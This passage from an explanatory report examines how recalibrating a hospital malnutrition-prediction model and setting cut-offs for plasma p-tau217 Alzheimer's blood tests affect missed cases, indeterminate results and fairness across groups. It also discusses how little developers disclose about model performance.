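| Sensitivity | 75% | 35% |
| Precision | 47% | 60% |

Recalibration made the probabilities much more accurate, but it more than doubled the number of missed patients. Among women, sensitivity fell to 27%. The hospitals had chosen their thresholds, between 44% and 58%, to suit the inflated scores, so far fewer patients scored above them after recalibration lowered the scores.

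The remedy is to lower the thresholds as well. Recalibration didn't change the order of the patients, so a new threshold of roughly 24% would flag about the same people as the old one of 50%. Compared with using recalibrated scores at the old thresholds, this would find about 1,600 more malnourished patients and raise about 2,500 more false alarms. A false alarm here leads to an unnecessary dietitian's visit, so many hospitals would probably accept this ratio of fewer than two false alarms per extra case.

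This audit could also have missed patients whom the model scored too low. It included only people a dietitian had assessed, and the dietitians used the model to decide whom to see, so they might never have assessed a malnourished patient with a low score.

### Blood tests with an indeterminate zone

Memory clinics can use a simpler form of abstention. Some blood tests for p-tau217, a form of tau, have two cut-offs for judging whether a patient has amyloid in the brain. Results between the two are indeterminate, and the patient may need a brain scan or a spinal-fluid test.

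*Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay* reports results for two groups of patients at a Chinese memory clinic, with cut-offs set for 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Earlier patients | Patients enrolled prospectively |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate | 26.5% | 17.1% |
| Positive results that were wrong | 3% | 1% |
| Negative results that were wrong | 14% | 13% |

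About one in seven patients with a negative result had amyloid, so a patient can be missed even when the result is outside the indeterminate zone. The cut-offs were 1.54 and 3.94 in the first group and 2.77 and 4.66 in the second, so a patient with a level of 2.5 would be indeterminate by the first pair and negative by the second. A clinic that used either pair on new patients might have more errors than the table shows.

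A single cut-off classifies everyone but makes more mistakes. In *Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181*, a single cut-off missed 5 of 107 people with amyloid and falsely flagged 19 of 92 without it.

The choice of cut-off matters even more in people without symptoms. *Plasma Phosphorylated Tau 217 to Identify Preclinical Alzheimer Disease* reports that the test detected only 46% of cognitively healthy people who had amyloid when the cut-off was set for 95% specificity.

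Some evidence compares accuracy between APOE4 carriers and non-carriers, but it doesn't cover the indeterminate zone. *Identify biological Alzheimer’s disease using a novel nucleic acid–linked protein immunoassay* compared p-tau217 results with amyloid scans. Among APOE4 carriers, sensitivity was above 85%, and more than 75% of negative results were correct. Sensitivity was slightly lower in non-carriers.

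Negative results can still be less reliable for carriers, because carriers are more likely to have amyloid. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, and 70% of carriers and 30% of non-carriers at a clinic have amyloid. Then 21% of carriers' negative results would be wrong, compared with 5% of non-carriers'.

These tests use fixed cut-offs rather than conformal prediction. A lower cut-off that catches 95% of people with amyloid resembles the threshold calibrated on true cases in the section on mathematical results. But it lacks that method's adjustment for the number of calibration patients, so it doesn't guarantee a 5% limit on missed cases among new patients.

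### What developers make public

Outsiders may learn little about a model from its developer, and Epic's model is an example. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with Epic as their source for the company's own accuracy figures, and Dutta and colleagues note that full details of the model's development are available to Epic's customers. The public evidence on how the model performs by race and sex comes largely from hospitals that chose to test it themselves.

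The JAMA research letter mentioned in the section on audits found that public evidence for authorised dementia devices is also limited. Without separate results for APOE4 carriers and non-carriers, a clinic can't tell whether a device misses more cases among carriers or more often gives them no answer.
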